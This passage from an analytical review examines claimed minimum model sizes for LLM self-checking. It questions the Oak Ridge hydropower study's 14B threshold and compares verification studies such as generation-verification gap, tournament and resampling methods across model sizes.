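The table compares the share rejected according to this calculation with the share that Yoon and colleagues report.

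| Model and validation | Reported rejection rate | Rate implied by precision and recall |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B, lenient | 29.6% | 1.5% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, moderate | 48.5% | 47.7% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, stringent | 63.2% | 13.8% |
| Qwen 32B, lenient | 30.8% | 3.2% |
| Qwen 32B, moderate | 30.8% | 2.4% |
| Qwen 32B, stringent | 30.8% | 7.2% |
| Llama 70B, lenient | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Llama 70B, moderate | 3.2% | 39.3% |
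| Llama 70B, stringent | 7.5% | 16.5% |

The two rates roughly agree in only two of the nine rows. A different base for the rejection rate, such as all fields including blank ones, can't explain the mismatch in the other seven. Changing the base would scale a model's three rates by the same factor and so keep their order, but Llama 70B's rejection rate is lower with moderate than with stringent validation in one column and higher in the other.

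This casts doubt on Llama 70B's improvement as well. Another oddity is that the model's stringent scores (precision 0.691, recall 0.862, F1 0.767) are identical to Qwen 32B's single-step scores. The match could be a coincidence, or somebody may have copied the wrong row. Yoon and colleagues rank Llama 70B's stringent result as the best in the study.

### A possible change in scoring

The most likely explanation is that Yoon and colleagues scored the validated outputs of the four smaller models differently from their single-step outputs. This is an inference from the published numbers.

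A recall of exactly 1.000 in 12 results suggests a scoring rule that never records a miss. For example, the rule might ignore fields the model leaves blank, or count each missing value as a wrong extraction. The second rule would distort precision and recall but not F1, which penalises missing and wrong values equally. Qwen 14B's F1 of 0.640 could therefore, in principle, be right even though the recall reported with it is wrong.

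But if the model's real recall was still at most 0.490, it would need a precision of at least 0.92 to reach that F1. In the example with 1,000 reference values, it would have to delete about 248 of its 289 wrong values without losing any of the 490 right ones. A check instructed to reject any value that isn't word for word in the text is unlikely to be that accurate. A check that accurate would also have rejected about 32% of the values, not 91.2%.

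Counting missing values as wrong doesn't explain the small models' results. Qwen 0.6B rejected so few values with lenient validation that its F1 should have stayed above 0.32, but the published score is 0.066. For F1 to fall that far, the scoring must have treated many values as right before validation and wrong afterwards.

Yoon and colleagues' single-step F1 scores for each of six categories of information, such as flow, elevation and storage, also support this. These scores involve no validation, so they should be broadly in line with the overall single-step scores. The table gives each model's simple average across the six categories.

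| Model | Overall single-step F1 | Average of the six category F1 scores | F1 after validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.6B | 0.348 | 0.076 | 0.066–0.079 |
| Llama 1B | 0.318 | 0.086 | 0.067–0.090 |
| Llama 3B | 0.344 | 0.081 | 0.102–0.132 |
| Qwen 14B | 0.551 | 0.537 | 0.513–0.640 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.630 | 0.530 | 0.515–0.631 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.767 | 0.559 | 0.742–0.766 |
| Llama 70B | 0.702 | 0.623 | 0.701–0.767 |

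Without validation, the three small models' category averages are all below 0.09, which is close to their validated scores and far below their overall single-step scores. If the category scores and the validated scores used the same method, validation barely changed the scores of Qwen 0.6B and Llama 1B and slightly improved Llama 3B's. The apparent collapse would then come from comparing scores from two different methods.

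The averages are rough because they give storage, which has one field, the same weight as basic information, which has four. The study may also have combined fields differently in its overall scores. Even so, weighting alone is unlikely to explain the difference between 0.348 and 0.076. Qwen 0.6B's F1 is only 0.205 in its best category.

On this reading, the models up to 3B and those from 14B up still differ greatly, but the difference appears before any checking takes place. The small models are bad at extracting these facts, especially at leaving fields blank, and Qwen 14B is much better at it. That is useful when choosing a model for this task, but it isn't evidence that self-validation starts to work at 14B parameters.

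Confirming this would require GPT-4o mini's reference labels and each model's values before and after validation. The study links to a public database and a code repository, whose scoring scripts might show any change in method. The database can't replace the labels because it holds different information from the 17 fields. *Comprehensive Database of Environmental Mitigations Extracted from FERC-Licensed Hydropower Projects* (Ruggles, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) describes it as an inventory of the environmental measures that regulators required in 461 licences. With the labels and both sets of values, a few lines of code could count the right and wrong values each check deleted and calculate the false rejection and false acceptance rates for all seven models.

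## Comparing other reported minimum sizes

Besides the 14B figure from Oak Ridge, researchers have reported minimum sizes for language models ranging from about 3B to about 100B parameters. Most of these figures concern different abilities, and several don't involve a model checking its own answers, so they conflict less than they seem to.

### The 100B minimum for chain of thought

The best-known minimum, and one of the oldest, comes from *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022). The study gave models a few example questions and answers before each problem, either with or without the reasoning steps. The models included OpenAI's GPT-3 at four sizes from 0.35B to 175B, and Google's LaMDA (0.4B to 137B) and PaLM (8B to 540B). On mathematical word problems, showing the steps raised accuracy only in models of around 100B parameters. It lowered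 accuracy in most models under 10B, and the smaller models tended to write fluent reasoning that made no sense.

The gaps between the tested sizes of these models are too wide to place the minimum precisely. The sizes went from 6.7B to 175B for GPT-3, from 62B to 540B for PaLM and from 68B to 137B for LaMDA. Wei and colleagues also describe the GPT-3 sizes as presumed.

The 2022 measure was whether worked steps in the prompt help, which is narrower than the ability to reason. Srivastava and colleagues found that such prompts add little or nothing for many recent small models. By the 2022 measure, a model like this would fall short of the minimum at any size, even if it solved nine problems in ten.

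Some of the early failures had causes other than poor reasoning, or in addition to it. Wei and colleagues noticed that small models often repeated themselves or never reached a final answer that software could read. Srivastava and colleagues later showed how much the grading method can matter by having humans and several automatic methods grade the same 100 GSM8K answers from each of two models.

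| Grading method | SmolLM2 1.7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Human graders | 43 | 81 |
| Parsing the response with fixed patterns | 37 | 84 |
| A widely used test harness | 18 | 22 |
| Asking for the answer only | 5 | 18 |

The two models' scores differ by 4 points with the test harness and by 38 points with human graders. On a set of easy science questions, the 8B model scored 3% with parsing and 93% with human graders. A study could therefore find a minimum size, or miss one, because of how the answers were scored.

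The 100B figure soon became a general guideline. The survey *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) reports that reasoning seems to emerge at about that scale and suggests that using large models may be more effective than training small ones for specific tasks. *LLM2IR* (2026) still describes chain of thought as reliable only in large models, such as those over 100B.

*Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners* (2022) reached a similar conclusion about formal proofs, in which a model has to derive a statement step by step from given facts. Only the largest model tested could do this, but the share of invalid steps fell steadily as models got larger, even among those too small to complete a proof.

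### Self-verification in GPT-3

Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2022) make a claim closer to self-validation in *Large Language Models are Better Reasoners with Self-Verification*. Their method selects among several answers by working backwards. Suppose a problem asks how much a teacher pays for four packs of pens at $9 each, and one candidate answer is $36. The method adds this answer to the problem as a fact, hides one of the original numbers, such as the $9 price, and asks the model to recover it. If four packs cost $36, each costs $9, which matches the problem. A candidate answer of $30 would give a price of $7.50, which doesn't match.

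The model produces five candidate answers, then attempts the backward problem ten times for each. The method returns the candidate with the most matches. For questions without numbers to hide, the model instead judges whether all the statements are true together.

Weng and colleagues tested self-verification on GPT-3 models of 0.4B, 1.3B, 7B and 175B parameters. They found that it tended to work better in larger models and was hard to use with small ones, which often produced faulty text during the check. They call self-verification an emergent property of larger models, meaning one that smaller models lack. They don't name a minimum size, and they couldn't have derived a useful one from their data because they tested no model between 7B and 175B.

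Their main results cover two versions of GPT-3, which they list at the same size. The table gives the share of GSM8K problems solved.

| Method | code-davinci-001 (175B) | code-davinci-002 (175B) |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 13.8% | 60.8% |
| Chain of thought with self-verification | 13.9% | 65.1% |
| Majority vote | 23.4% | 78.0% |
| Majority vote with self-verification | 23.6% | 78.3% |

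Self-verification raised the score of the newer model, code-davinci-002, by 4.3 points and that of the older one by 0.1. Someone who had tested only the older model could have concluded that 175B parameters were too few. The two models differ in training, and Weng and colleagues describe only code-davinci-002 as instruction-tuned.

The gain also looks much smaller next to a majority vote. Voting alone took the newer model to 78.0%, and self-verification added only 0.3 points. On 601 problems where the candidates included one correct answer and at least one wrong one, self-verification picked the correct answer 58.9% of the time, compared with 35.7% for a random choice. But these results aren't good evidence that a 175B model gains much from checking its answers once voting is available.

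### Moral self-correction at 22B and 3.8B

For moral self-correction, the reported minimum fell by more than 80% in under two years. *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (Ganguli, Askell and colleagues, 2023) describes three experiments testing whether models would avoid harmful outputs when told to. Anthropic had trained the models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards responses that people prefer. The paper reports that the ability emerges at 22B parameters and typically improves with size and further RLHF training. Ganguli and colleagues argue that models of this size have the ability because they can follow instructions and have learned complex ideas such as stereotyping and discrimination.

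Liu, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction*, put the minimum at 3.8B parameters. They compared results with and without an instruction to avoid bias and stereotyping, using two social bias benchmarks. In Winogender, a model chooses a pronoun for a person in a given occupation, and the scoring counts "they" as fair. BBQ asks questions such as which of two people did something. In the versions Liu and colleagues used, the text doesn't give the answer, so the only correct response is that nobody can tell.

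The instruction improved the scores of Microsoft's 3.8B Phi-3 and of Llama 2 at 7B, 13B and 70B, but lowered those of the 1B OLMo model. Two GPT-2 models, both under 1B, couldn't produce answers in the required format and scored around zero even without the instruction.

The 3.8B figure depends heavily on Phi-3, the only model between 1B and 7B that Liu and colleagues tested. Phi-3 came from a different family from the models above and below it, and it was unusually good at the task. It beat even the 70B Llama 2 on BBQ, which they attribute to its safety training. Without Phi-3, the experiment would have produced a minimum of 7B. That is still far below 22B, so the fall doesn't depend on one model.

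The same study contains a second, much higher minimum. In another test, the models first explained how to avoid bias and then answered. Only the 70B model gained from this on every task. The 13B model did worse than with the plain instruction, and the 7B model did better on some tasks. Liu and colleagues conclude that models below 70B can't give informative explanations of this kind. A reader could therefore cite the study for a minimum of either 3.8B or 70B, depending on whether the model first has to explain how to avoid bias.

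Moral self-correction is weak evidence about self-validation. A model can improve in these tests by following the instruction, without finding a fault in its own output. When instructed to answer with the pronoun "they", which reveals the answer, every model from 3.8B up scored perfectly on Winogender. When instructed to be biased, the 7B and 70B Llama 2 models became less fair on every task. Both results suggest that the tests mostly measure how well a model follows instructions.

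### The 13B citations

Two recent papers cite a limit of 13B, and neither citation leads to an experiment that found one.

The Oak Ridge study *Scaling Open-Weight Large Language Models for Hydropower Regulatory Information Extraction* quotes a source that describes reasoning as "non-existent in models up to 13B parameters" and present in models above 100B. It attributes the quotation to a 2024 survey by Wei Zhang, Li Chen and Xiaoming Wang. But the reference has a placeholder, "2024.xxxxx", in place of the survey's identifying number, and searches for the title and the quoted words found no such paper. The nearest match, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, has different authors and came out in 2025. The quotation is best treated as unsupported unless the original is found.

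Even a genuine source would have given Yoon and colleagues little support. They argue that their 14B model could benefit from validation because it is in the critical range between 13B and 100B. The quotation doesn't specify where in that range a change occurs, so it gives no reason to expect one at 14B rather than at 30B or 80B. It is also hard to reconcile with their own chain-of-thought results, which improved only in the three smallest models.

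The other citation is in Khan and Khan (2026), *The Cognitive Companion*, which describes a system for monitoring AI agents. Khan and Khan write that models below about 13B struggle to correct their own reasoning errors through prompting alone, and they credit this finding to *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023). Huang and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and the 70B version of Llama 2. They didn't test a 13B model or propose a size limit. All four models lost accuracy when they tried to correct their reasoning without outside help. The 70B model's failure is evidence against a 13B limit, because such a limit implies that larger models can correct themselves.

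Khan and Khan present their system as a way around the supposed limit. A monitor reads an agent's recent steps and adds guidance if the agent is repeating itself or drifting off its task. In one version, Gemma 4 E4B, which is well below 13B parameters, acts as both agent and monitor. The monitor reduced repetition by 52% to 62% on tasks where the agent tended to loop. Noticing repetition is probably much easier than noticing a wrong answer, but the result still doesn't fit well with the idea that a small model can't usefully judge its own work.

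Khan and Khan also suggest their own boundary of about 3B, because the monitor didn't improve the output of Qwen2.5 1.5B or Llama 3.2 1B. They call it exploratory. The evidence comes from two models and three tasks, with a simpler measure of quality than in the main experiment and no model between 1.5B and E4B. A later paper could easily cite a 3B minimum without mentioning that it was exploratory.

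### Why reported minimums fall

The model size needed for a given level of performance has dropped quickly. In the 2022 tests by Weng and colleagues, the stronger 175B model solved 60.8% of GSM8K with chain-of-thought prompts. Srivastava and colleagues measured 70.0% for Qwen2.5 1.5B, which has less than a hundredth of the parameters. The two studies used different prompts and grading, and Srivastava and colleagues note that models may have seen GSM8K during training, so the real improvement could be smaller.

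They therefore also asked models to sort lists of 8, 16 or 32 random numbers, which the models could not have memorised in advance. The next table compares the results for one model family.

| Qwen2.5 model | GSM8K | Sorting, average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 46.8% | 2.6% |
| 1.5B | 70.0% | 29.1% |
| 3B | 84.7% | 39.9% |
| 7B | 91.8% | 57.7% |

If we required a score of at least 50%, the minimum size among these models would be 1.5B for GSM8K and 7B for sorting. Neither column has an obvious jump where it crosses 50%.

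More training data is one reason that small models have improved. According to Srivastava and colleagues, Qwen2.5 was trained on 18 trillion tokens, or about 2,600 per parameter for the 7B model. They credit this and the training that followed for its large lead over Mistral's 7B model, and they conclude that sudden improvements with size depend on the model family. Wei and colleagues warned in 2022 that size is often confounded with other factors, such as training compute. If developers also trained their larger models more, part of the apparent effect of size was due to training.

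Distillation is another reason, since it lets a small model imitate reasoning it might not have developed by itself. *Your thoughts tell who you are* (2025) describes the Qwen3 models from 0.6B to 14B as distilled from the 32B version. If the Oak Ridge team's Qwen models belong to this series, as their sizes suggest, even the 14B model that defines the threshold got some of its ability from a model more than twice its size.

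Distilled models still differ from their teachers. In the same study, a classifier distinguished the reasoning traces of the 0.6B model from those of the 32B model with 80% to 93% accuracy. Its accuracy fell as the models being compared got closer in size, which is more consistent with gradual change than with a sharp break.

How much a small model gains from a larger one's reasoning may also depend on how many examples it sees. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* reports that fine-tuning on only 29 of DeepSeek R1's reasoning traces brought out substantial reasoning ability in Qwen2.5 32B, while the 1.5B and 7B versions improved little or got worse. That places the minimum size for learning from 29 examples somewhere between 7B and 32B. The paper interprets such light training as activating abilities the model already has. A small model may need much more training to acquire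 them.

Instruction tuning also lowers reported minimum sizes, partly because it teaches models to answer in the form a test requires. The GPT-2 models in Liu and colleagues' study scored around zero largely because they couldn't answer in the required form. A modern instruction-tuned model of the same size might still be biased, but would be more likely to give an answer the researchers could score.

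Release date may sometimes be a better guide to a model's ability than parameter count. *The Metacognitive Bottleneck* (2025) tested 38 models on Japanese riddles and found that newer models scored higher, while parameter count didn't predict accuracy. Reasoning models solved about 19% of the riddles and other models about 9%. Most scores were low, which makes any effect of size harder to see, and riddles are an unusual test. Still, a minimum measured on models from 2022 or 2023 is a poor guide to what a model released in late 2026 can do.

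It is less clear that the minimum model size for self-validation has fallen in the same way, because nearly all the evidence of improvement concerns solving problems or following instructions.

### The claims side by side

The table below lists each reported minimum, what the study measured, and whether the model had to judge its own output. Weng and colleagues and the Oak Ridge team tested self-judgment most directly, but each tested models that were far apart in size.

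| Source | Ability and measure | Models | Reported minimum | Judges own output? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | Gain in accuracy from worked steps in the prompt, on mathematical word problems | GPT-3, LaMDA, PaLM and others, 0.35B–540B | About 100B | No |
| *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners* | Writing formal proofs, judged step by step | OpenAI models of several sizes | Largest model only | No |
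| Weng and colleagues | Gain in accuracy from selecting answers by backward checks, on reasoning problems | GPT-3 at 0.4B, 1.3B, 7B and 175B | "Larger" models, no figure | Yes |
| Ganguli and colleagues | Avoiding harmful outputs when told to, in three experiments | Anthropic's RLHF-trained models | 22B | No |
| Liu and colleagues | Gain in fairness from an instruction, on Winogender and BBQ | GPT-2, OLMo, Phi-3 and Llama 2, 0.36B–70B | 3.8B, or 70B if the model explains first | No |
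| Srivastava and colleagues | Accuracy on mathematics, science, common sense and sorting | 72 small models from six families | Varies by family | No |
| *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* | Gain in reasoning performance from training on 29 examples | Qwen2.5 at 1.5B, 7B and 32B | Between 7B and 32B | No |
| Yoon and colleagues | F1 after validating facts extracted from hydropower licences | Qwen, Llama and GPT-OSS, 0.6B–70B | 14B | Yes |
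| Khan and Khan | Gain in output quality from a monitor's guidance, on multi-step tasks | Llama 3.2 1B, Qwen2.5 1.5B and Gemma 4 E4B | About 3B, exploratory | Yes, when one model fills both roles |

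## Checks that accept, reject or select answers

In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested self-checking in 21 models from 0.5B to 72B. These included seven sizes from one Qwen generation, spaced much more closely than the sizes the Oak Ridge team or Weng and colleagues used. Lu and colleagues later tested 37 models over the same range. Both studies concern checks that leave an answer unchanged. They seem at first to disagree about whether larger models gain more from checking themselves.

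### Four procedures and how they fail

The cheapest check reads a probability. The model gets the problem and an answer, such as $30 for the teacher's pens, and an instruction to reply "Correct" or "Incorrect". Software then compares the probabilities of the two words:

score = P("Correct") / (P("Correct") + P("Incorrect"))

This check requires the model to read the problem and answer once and write at most one token. But the model can't recalculate the answer, so the score may largely reflect how plausible the answer looks. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, a 2026 study, Qwen2.5 7B was worse at detecting its own wrong answers than wrong answers from elsewhere. On a sensitivity scale where zero is guessing, it scored 1.78 for its own errors, 2.57 for plausible errors it hadn't made, and 5.08 for answers unrelated to the question. It tended strongly to approve its own answers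 but readily rejected the unrelated ones.

Using a probability to accept or reject answers also requires a cutoff. A fixed cutoff, such as 0.8, accepts nearly every answer if the model is biased towards "Correct". The alternative is to keep the highest-scoring share of the answers to each question, which requires several attempts per question.

In a reasoned check, the model writes a justification before it gives a verdict or a mark from 1 to 10. Writing the justification can expose an error, such as an answer that assumes a shop will split packs when it won't. The justification can be a few dozen words long, as in Song and colleagues' prompts, or a complete second solution. Marks tend to cluster near the top of the scale, which makes it hard to separate good answers from bad. Every model Song and colleagues examined gave 10 more often than any other mark.

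Small models can fail by rejecting too many correct answers as well as by approving everything. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) reports that Gemma 3 1B accepted only 32% of correct answers to a set of logic puzzles, and that training raised this to just 36%.

In a tournament, the model compares answers in pairs instead of giving them marks. The one it judges better advances, until one answer is left. Eight answers need seven comparisons, and the model reads two solutions in each. The order of the two solutions can sway the model. *Knockout LLM Assessment* (2025) corrects for this by running each comparison in both orders, which doubles the number of comparisons. *Joint Consistency* (2026) describes a tournament that saves comparisons by pairing only attempts that reached different answers.

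Mistakes accumulate over the rounds of a knockout tournament. In *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026), a panel of verifiers preferred the right solution to a wrong one 87.9% of the time. If matches were independent, a single right answer among eight would win all three of its matches about 68% of the time at that rate. The tournament reached 70% accuracy. Comparing every pair raised this to 75.7%, close to the 80% of problems for which at least one of the eight attempts was right, but took 28 comparisons instead of seven.

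Even large hosted models are poor at this kind of choice. According to *The Self-Verification Cliff*, GPT-5.4-mini produced at least one correct answer in eight attempts on 54.7% of AIME problems, but picked a correct one on only 41.9%. Its choices achieved 36% of the improvement that perfect selection would have brought.

The last procedure is to resample until the check accepts an answer. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for its success on a single question. If *s* is the chance that the check accepts any one attempt, then after at most *N* attempts

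chance of a right final answer = precision × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

The earlier made-up check accepts 90% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones from a model that is right 60% of the time. It accepts 78% of attempts, so a question needs 1.3 attempts on average. The chance of a right final answer is 68.5% after three attempts, and further attempts cannot raise it above 69.2%. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) argues that every check that accepts some wrong answers has such a ceiling.

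That ceiling assumes that all questions are equally hard. Suppose the model is right 90% of the time on half the questions and 30% of the time on the other half. Average accuracy is still 60%, and precision over all the answers is still 69.2%. But resampling now levels off at 93.1% on the easy half and 39.1% on the hard half, an average of 66.1%, so the improvement is 6.1 points rather than 9.2. Overall precision is higher than this average because the check accepts more answers to easy questions, whereas resampling has to return an answer to every hard question too.

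Real questions vary a lot in how often a model solves them. Iyengar notes that Llama 3 8B solves an average MATH problem 27% of the time. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts should include a right answer on 96% of them. The true figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

Asking for several verdicts on the same answer helps little because the mistakes repeat. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers on MATH-500 were accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges. Taking the majority verdict raises the precision ceiling only if it increases the acceptance of right answers by a larger factor than the acceptance of wrong ones. It did the opposite on MATH-500 and lowered the ceiling, but it did not lower the ceiling on GPQA.

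### The generation-verification gap

Song and colleagues measure the benefit of a check with what they call the generation-verification gap. They draw many answers to each question, discard those the check rejects, and compare accuracy before and after:

gap = accuracy of the remaining answers − accuracy of all answers

They calculate both accuracies for each question and then average over the questions. Verifier gain instead pools the accepted answers to all questions. In the example with easy and hard questions, verifier gain is 9.2 points and the gap is 6.1. Verifier gain suits the clinic that hands rejected answers to a nurse, because it gives credit for skipping hard questions. The gap is more useful for a program that must answer every question.

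Like verifier gain, the gap can't exceed the model's error rate. Song and colleagues therefore also define a relative gap, which divides the improvement on each question by the room left for it:

relative gap = average of (accuracy after − accuracy before) / (1 − accuracy before)

A rise from 60% to 70% and a rise from 90% to 92.5% both count as a relative gap of 25%. This makes models of different sizes easier to compare. But on a question the model already gets right 99% of the time, a fall to 98% counts as −100%, so a few such questions can make the relative gap negative while the plain gap is positive. This happened to Qwen-1.5 7B with one of the reasoned scores.

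### How the gap changes with size

The experiments used base models to exclude the effects of later training. Each model wrote 128 answers to every GSM8K question and checked each answer once. The table shows the gap in percentage points for Qwen-1.5. The probability check keeps either the best-scoring fifth of the answers to each question or those that reach a fixed cutoff of 0.8. The reasoned-score check keeps answers marked at least 8. The tournament runs for five rounds.

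| Size | Accuracy before | Probability, best fifth | Probability, fixed cutoff | Reasoned verdict | Reasoned score | Tournament |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 11.3% | −1.42 | −3.68 | −0.02 | −0.01 | +0.44 |
| 1.8B | 32.8% | +2.70 | 0.00 | +1.58 | +0.95 | −0.44 |
| 4B | 50.2% | +4.63 | +0.89 | +2.36 | +2.14 | +2.08 |
| 7B | 53.2% | +7.42 | +6.13 | +4.07 | +1.84 | +3.59 |
| 14B | 63.9% | −5.61 | −1.06 | +1.79 | +1.69 | +3.16 |
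| 32B | 70.3% | −1.98 | +1.06 | +3.07 | +1.84 | −1.03 |
| 72B | 74.6% | +4.75 | +3.95 | +3.55 | +2.47 | +6.40 |

The probability check works well at 7B but is harmful at 14B, the size at which the Oak Ridge team reported that validation begins to work. The fifth of its answers that the 14B model gave the highest probability were right 5.6 percentage points less often than its answers overall. The 14B model lost accuracy with three of the four cutoffs that Song and colleagues tried. They suggest that this kind of check is unreliable, especially in small models, but that fits the table poorly, since the models from 1.8B to 7B did better with it than the 14B and 32B models.

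Reasoned checks are much steadier across model sizes than the probability check. Both kinds of reasoned check have a positive gap at every size from 1.8B up and essentially none at 0.5B. From these checks alone, we might put a threshold between 0.5B and 1.8B, whereas from the probability check alone we might conclude that models should stop checking their answers once they reach 14B.

Song and colleagues conclude that small models can't improve themselves this way, and give Qwen-1.5 0.5B, Qwen-2 0.5B and Llama 2 7B as examples. Their results fully support this only for Qwen-1.5 0.5B. Qwen-2 0.5B had a positive gap in seven of eight settings, including 3.4 to 4.6 points in three of the four settings for the probability check. Its reasoned checks gained less than a point, which is hard to distinguish from zero because a second set of results for the same checks differs by up to about half a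 point. Qwen-2 0.5B also started from 26% accuracy, compared with 11% for Qwen-1.5 0.5B, so a minimum size measured on one generation of models didn't hold for the next.

Their main finding is that, with a reasoned score, the relative gap grows roughly in proportion to the logarithm of pre-training compute. Compute depends on both the number of parameters and the amount of training text, so this is not strictly a result about size, although compute and size are closely linked within a model family. For Qwen-1.5, the relative gap rises from about zero at 0.5B to 15.0% at 72B. The rise is not quite as regular as Song and colleagues describe, since the 4B model has a larger relative gap (6.9%) than the 7B (5.5%). The plain gap shows no clear trend.

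The trend also largely disappears in instruction-tuned models, the kind people normally use. Song and colleagues repeated part of the work with these models and found no such trend in Qwen-1.5-Chat or Qwen2.5-Instruct. They did find it in Llama 2's chat models, but there were only three of those.

### Tasks where size does not help

No model benefited on questions of fact. Song and colleagues tested Natural Questions, a set of trivia-like questions, and found that accuracy rose from about 6% for the smallest Qwen models to 41% for Qwen-2 72B, but the gap stayed below one point at every size. A model that doesn't know a fact has little to check its answer against.

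In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught invented facts to models from four families, at sizes from 3B to 14B, and tested them during training. The models could reliably judge a statement of a fact before they could produce the fact themselves. This seems to contradict the point above, but the researchers supplied the statements in these tests. Recognising a right answer doesn't help a model whose own attempts don't include it. The check could also fail on familiar facts. After being trained on a changed fact, the models gave the new answer but still approved the old one when asked about it.

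Sudoku should suit self-checking, because a finished grid is easy to verify. On four-by-four puzzles, checking raised Qwen-2 72B's accuracy from 8.8% to 25.8% but did not improve the 7B model's. The same check lowered Llama 3 70B's accuracy and raised Llama 3.1 70B's by 5.5 points, so although the Qwen-2 results look like a high size threshold, parameter count can't be the only factor.

### Better verdicts without larger gains

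Lu and colleagues tested newer models on nine tasks, including Sudoku, competition mathematics and general knowledge. Each model judged its own answers, answers from its own family and answers from other families, and reasoned about each answer before giving a verdict. The analysis by size covers 21 post-trained Qwen2.5, Qwen3, Llama 3 and distilled DeepSeek models.

Larger models gave correct verdicts more often and rejected fewer right answers, but their false acceptance rates were less consistent and often rose with size. Self-verification brought the smallest gains of the three arrangements, and models that solved the problems better gained no more from it than weaker ones.

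These findings are compatible, as two made-up models show.

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Answers right before the check | 50% | 80% |
| Right answers accepted | 70% | 95% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 40% | 60% |
| Correct verdicts | 65% | 84% |
| Precision | 63.6% | 86.4% |
| Verifier gain | 13.6 points | 6.4 points |

The larger model's verdicts are correct far more often, mainly because it has more right answers to approve and approves nearly all of them. But it is worse than the smaller model at catching errors, and its check adds less than half as much. The row for correct verdicts is therefore misleading on its own, because it makes self-checking appear to improve with size.

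Lu and colleagues' results are therefore closer to Song and colleagues' than they first appear. Lu and colleagues attribute the difference to Song and colleagues' older models, and they also saw larger gains in Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 than in Qwen3 and DeepSeek. The choice of measure also matters, because Song and colleagues' upward trend appears in the relative gap for base models but not in the plain gap or in most of their instruction-tuned results.

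*Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), a smaller study, also found no simple benefit from size, since larger Llama models improved on one of the two error rates but got worse on the other.

### Does unprompted checking explain the small gains?

Lu and colleagues' explanation is that the newest models already check their work before they answer. They searched the solutions for phrases such as "let me check", "wait" and "that's wrong", and found at least one in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1–2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. If a model has already caught the errors it can catch, a second check should find few more.

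This is probably true in part. But the phrase count is a crude measure because it doesn't show whether a check found anything, and "wait" or "mistake" can appear in a solution for other reasons. The comparison is also only between two model families and two others, which differ in many ways besides how often they check. A more direct test would be to run the same weights with thinking on and off, as Qwen3 allows, to see whether the gain from a separate check returns.

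The explanation fits Qwen2.5 less well. Post-training raised its false acceptance rate and lowered its gain from self-verification, as it did for Qwen3. But Qwen2.5 hardly ever checks its work unprompted, so something else must have reduced its gain.

One possible explanation is that better models make subtler mistakes. Song and colleagues varied the answering model and the checking model separately, and found that the gap was larger with a stronger checker but smaller with a stronger answering model. When a model checks its own answers, its ability to answer and its ability to check change together, so the two effects can cancel.

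Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, tested 14 open models from 2B to 72B and GPT-4o and found the same pattern, with checkers rejecting the errors of strong models much less often than those of weak ones. A checker's own problem-solving ability helped most on problems of medium difficulty. It made little difference on easy problems and helped on hard ones only beyond a certain level. In some cases Qwen2.5 7B was as useful a checker as GPT-4o, because neither added much.

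Models are also lenient towards their own kind of mistake. Lu and colleagues found that a checker was more likely to accept a wrong solution the more it resembled the checker's own solutions. *Verification Mirage* (2026) isolates this effect in questions about medical images by comparing only wrong answers and adjusting for how lenient each checker is and which model wrote the answer. Every model still accepted its own errors more readily than those of other models.

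Together, these two effects could keep self-verification gains small even in a model that never checked its work unprompted. They also explain better than unprompted checking does why Lu and colleagues found that the same large models gain more when they check another model family's answers. Unprompted checking may explain why the gains of Qwen3 and DeepSeek are close to zero rather than just small.

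### Current small models

Kim's *SIEVE*, a study on the website of the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, provides the evidence most relevant to today's choices. It covers six instruction-tuned models from the Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families, with 2B to 31B parameters. Kim tested each model with no check, a naive self-check, a self-check in a separate verifier role, and an outside verifier, Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview.

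On GSM8K, the naive self-check improved none of the six models. Qwen3.5-4B lost 15.5 points. Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 4 E4B lost less, and their confidence intervals overlapped the results without a check. The loss was clearly distinguishable from zero only at the lower end of the size range. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, some Gemma models scored higher after checking themselves, but the gains were within the margin of error.

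An accept-or-reject verdict can't make a right answer wrong, so the 15.5-point loss must have come from what happened after a rejection, such as a worse second attempt or a refusal that counted as a failure. Sending rejected answers to a person could avoid this harm for a 4B model that rejects many of its right answers.

The lack of any gain is less informative for the larger models. Srivastava and colleagues measured 92% accuracy on GSM8K for Qwen2.5 7B, which is two generations older, so a current 27B or 31B model makes very few errors for a check to find. Showing whether a check raises accuracy at that size would take a harder benchmark, though GSM8K can still show whether a check lowers it.

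Gemini, a much stronger verifier, wasn't reliably better. With the same prompt, it wrongly rejected between 0% and 14.4% of correct GSM8K answers, depending on which model had written them. It also accepted up to 89.5% of wrong Gemma answers. That 89.5% may rest on few cases, since 17 out of 19 would give it, but it is consistent with the finding that errors from capable models are hard to spot. Kim concludes that the reliability of self-verification in small models does not depend simply on scale.

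### How much a larger model improves each check

The probability check doesn't improve consistently with size. In Qwen-1.5 it goes from helpful to harmful and back as the models get larger, and in Qwen-2 the gap from keeping the best fifth falls from 5.3 points at 1.5B to 2.4 at 72B. Tournaments are also erratic, since the 72B Qwen-1.5 model had the largest tournament gap in its family and the 32B model had the smallest.

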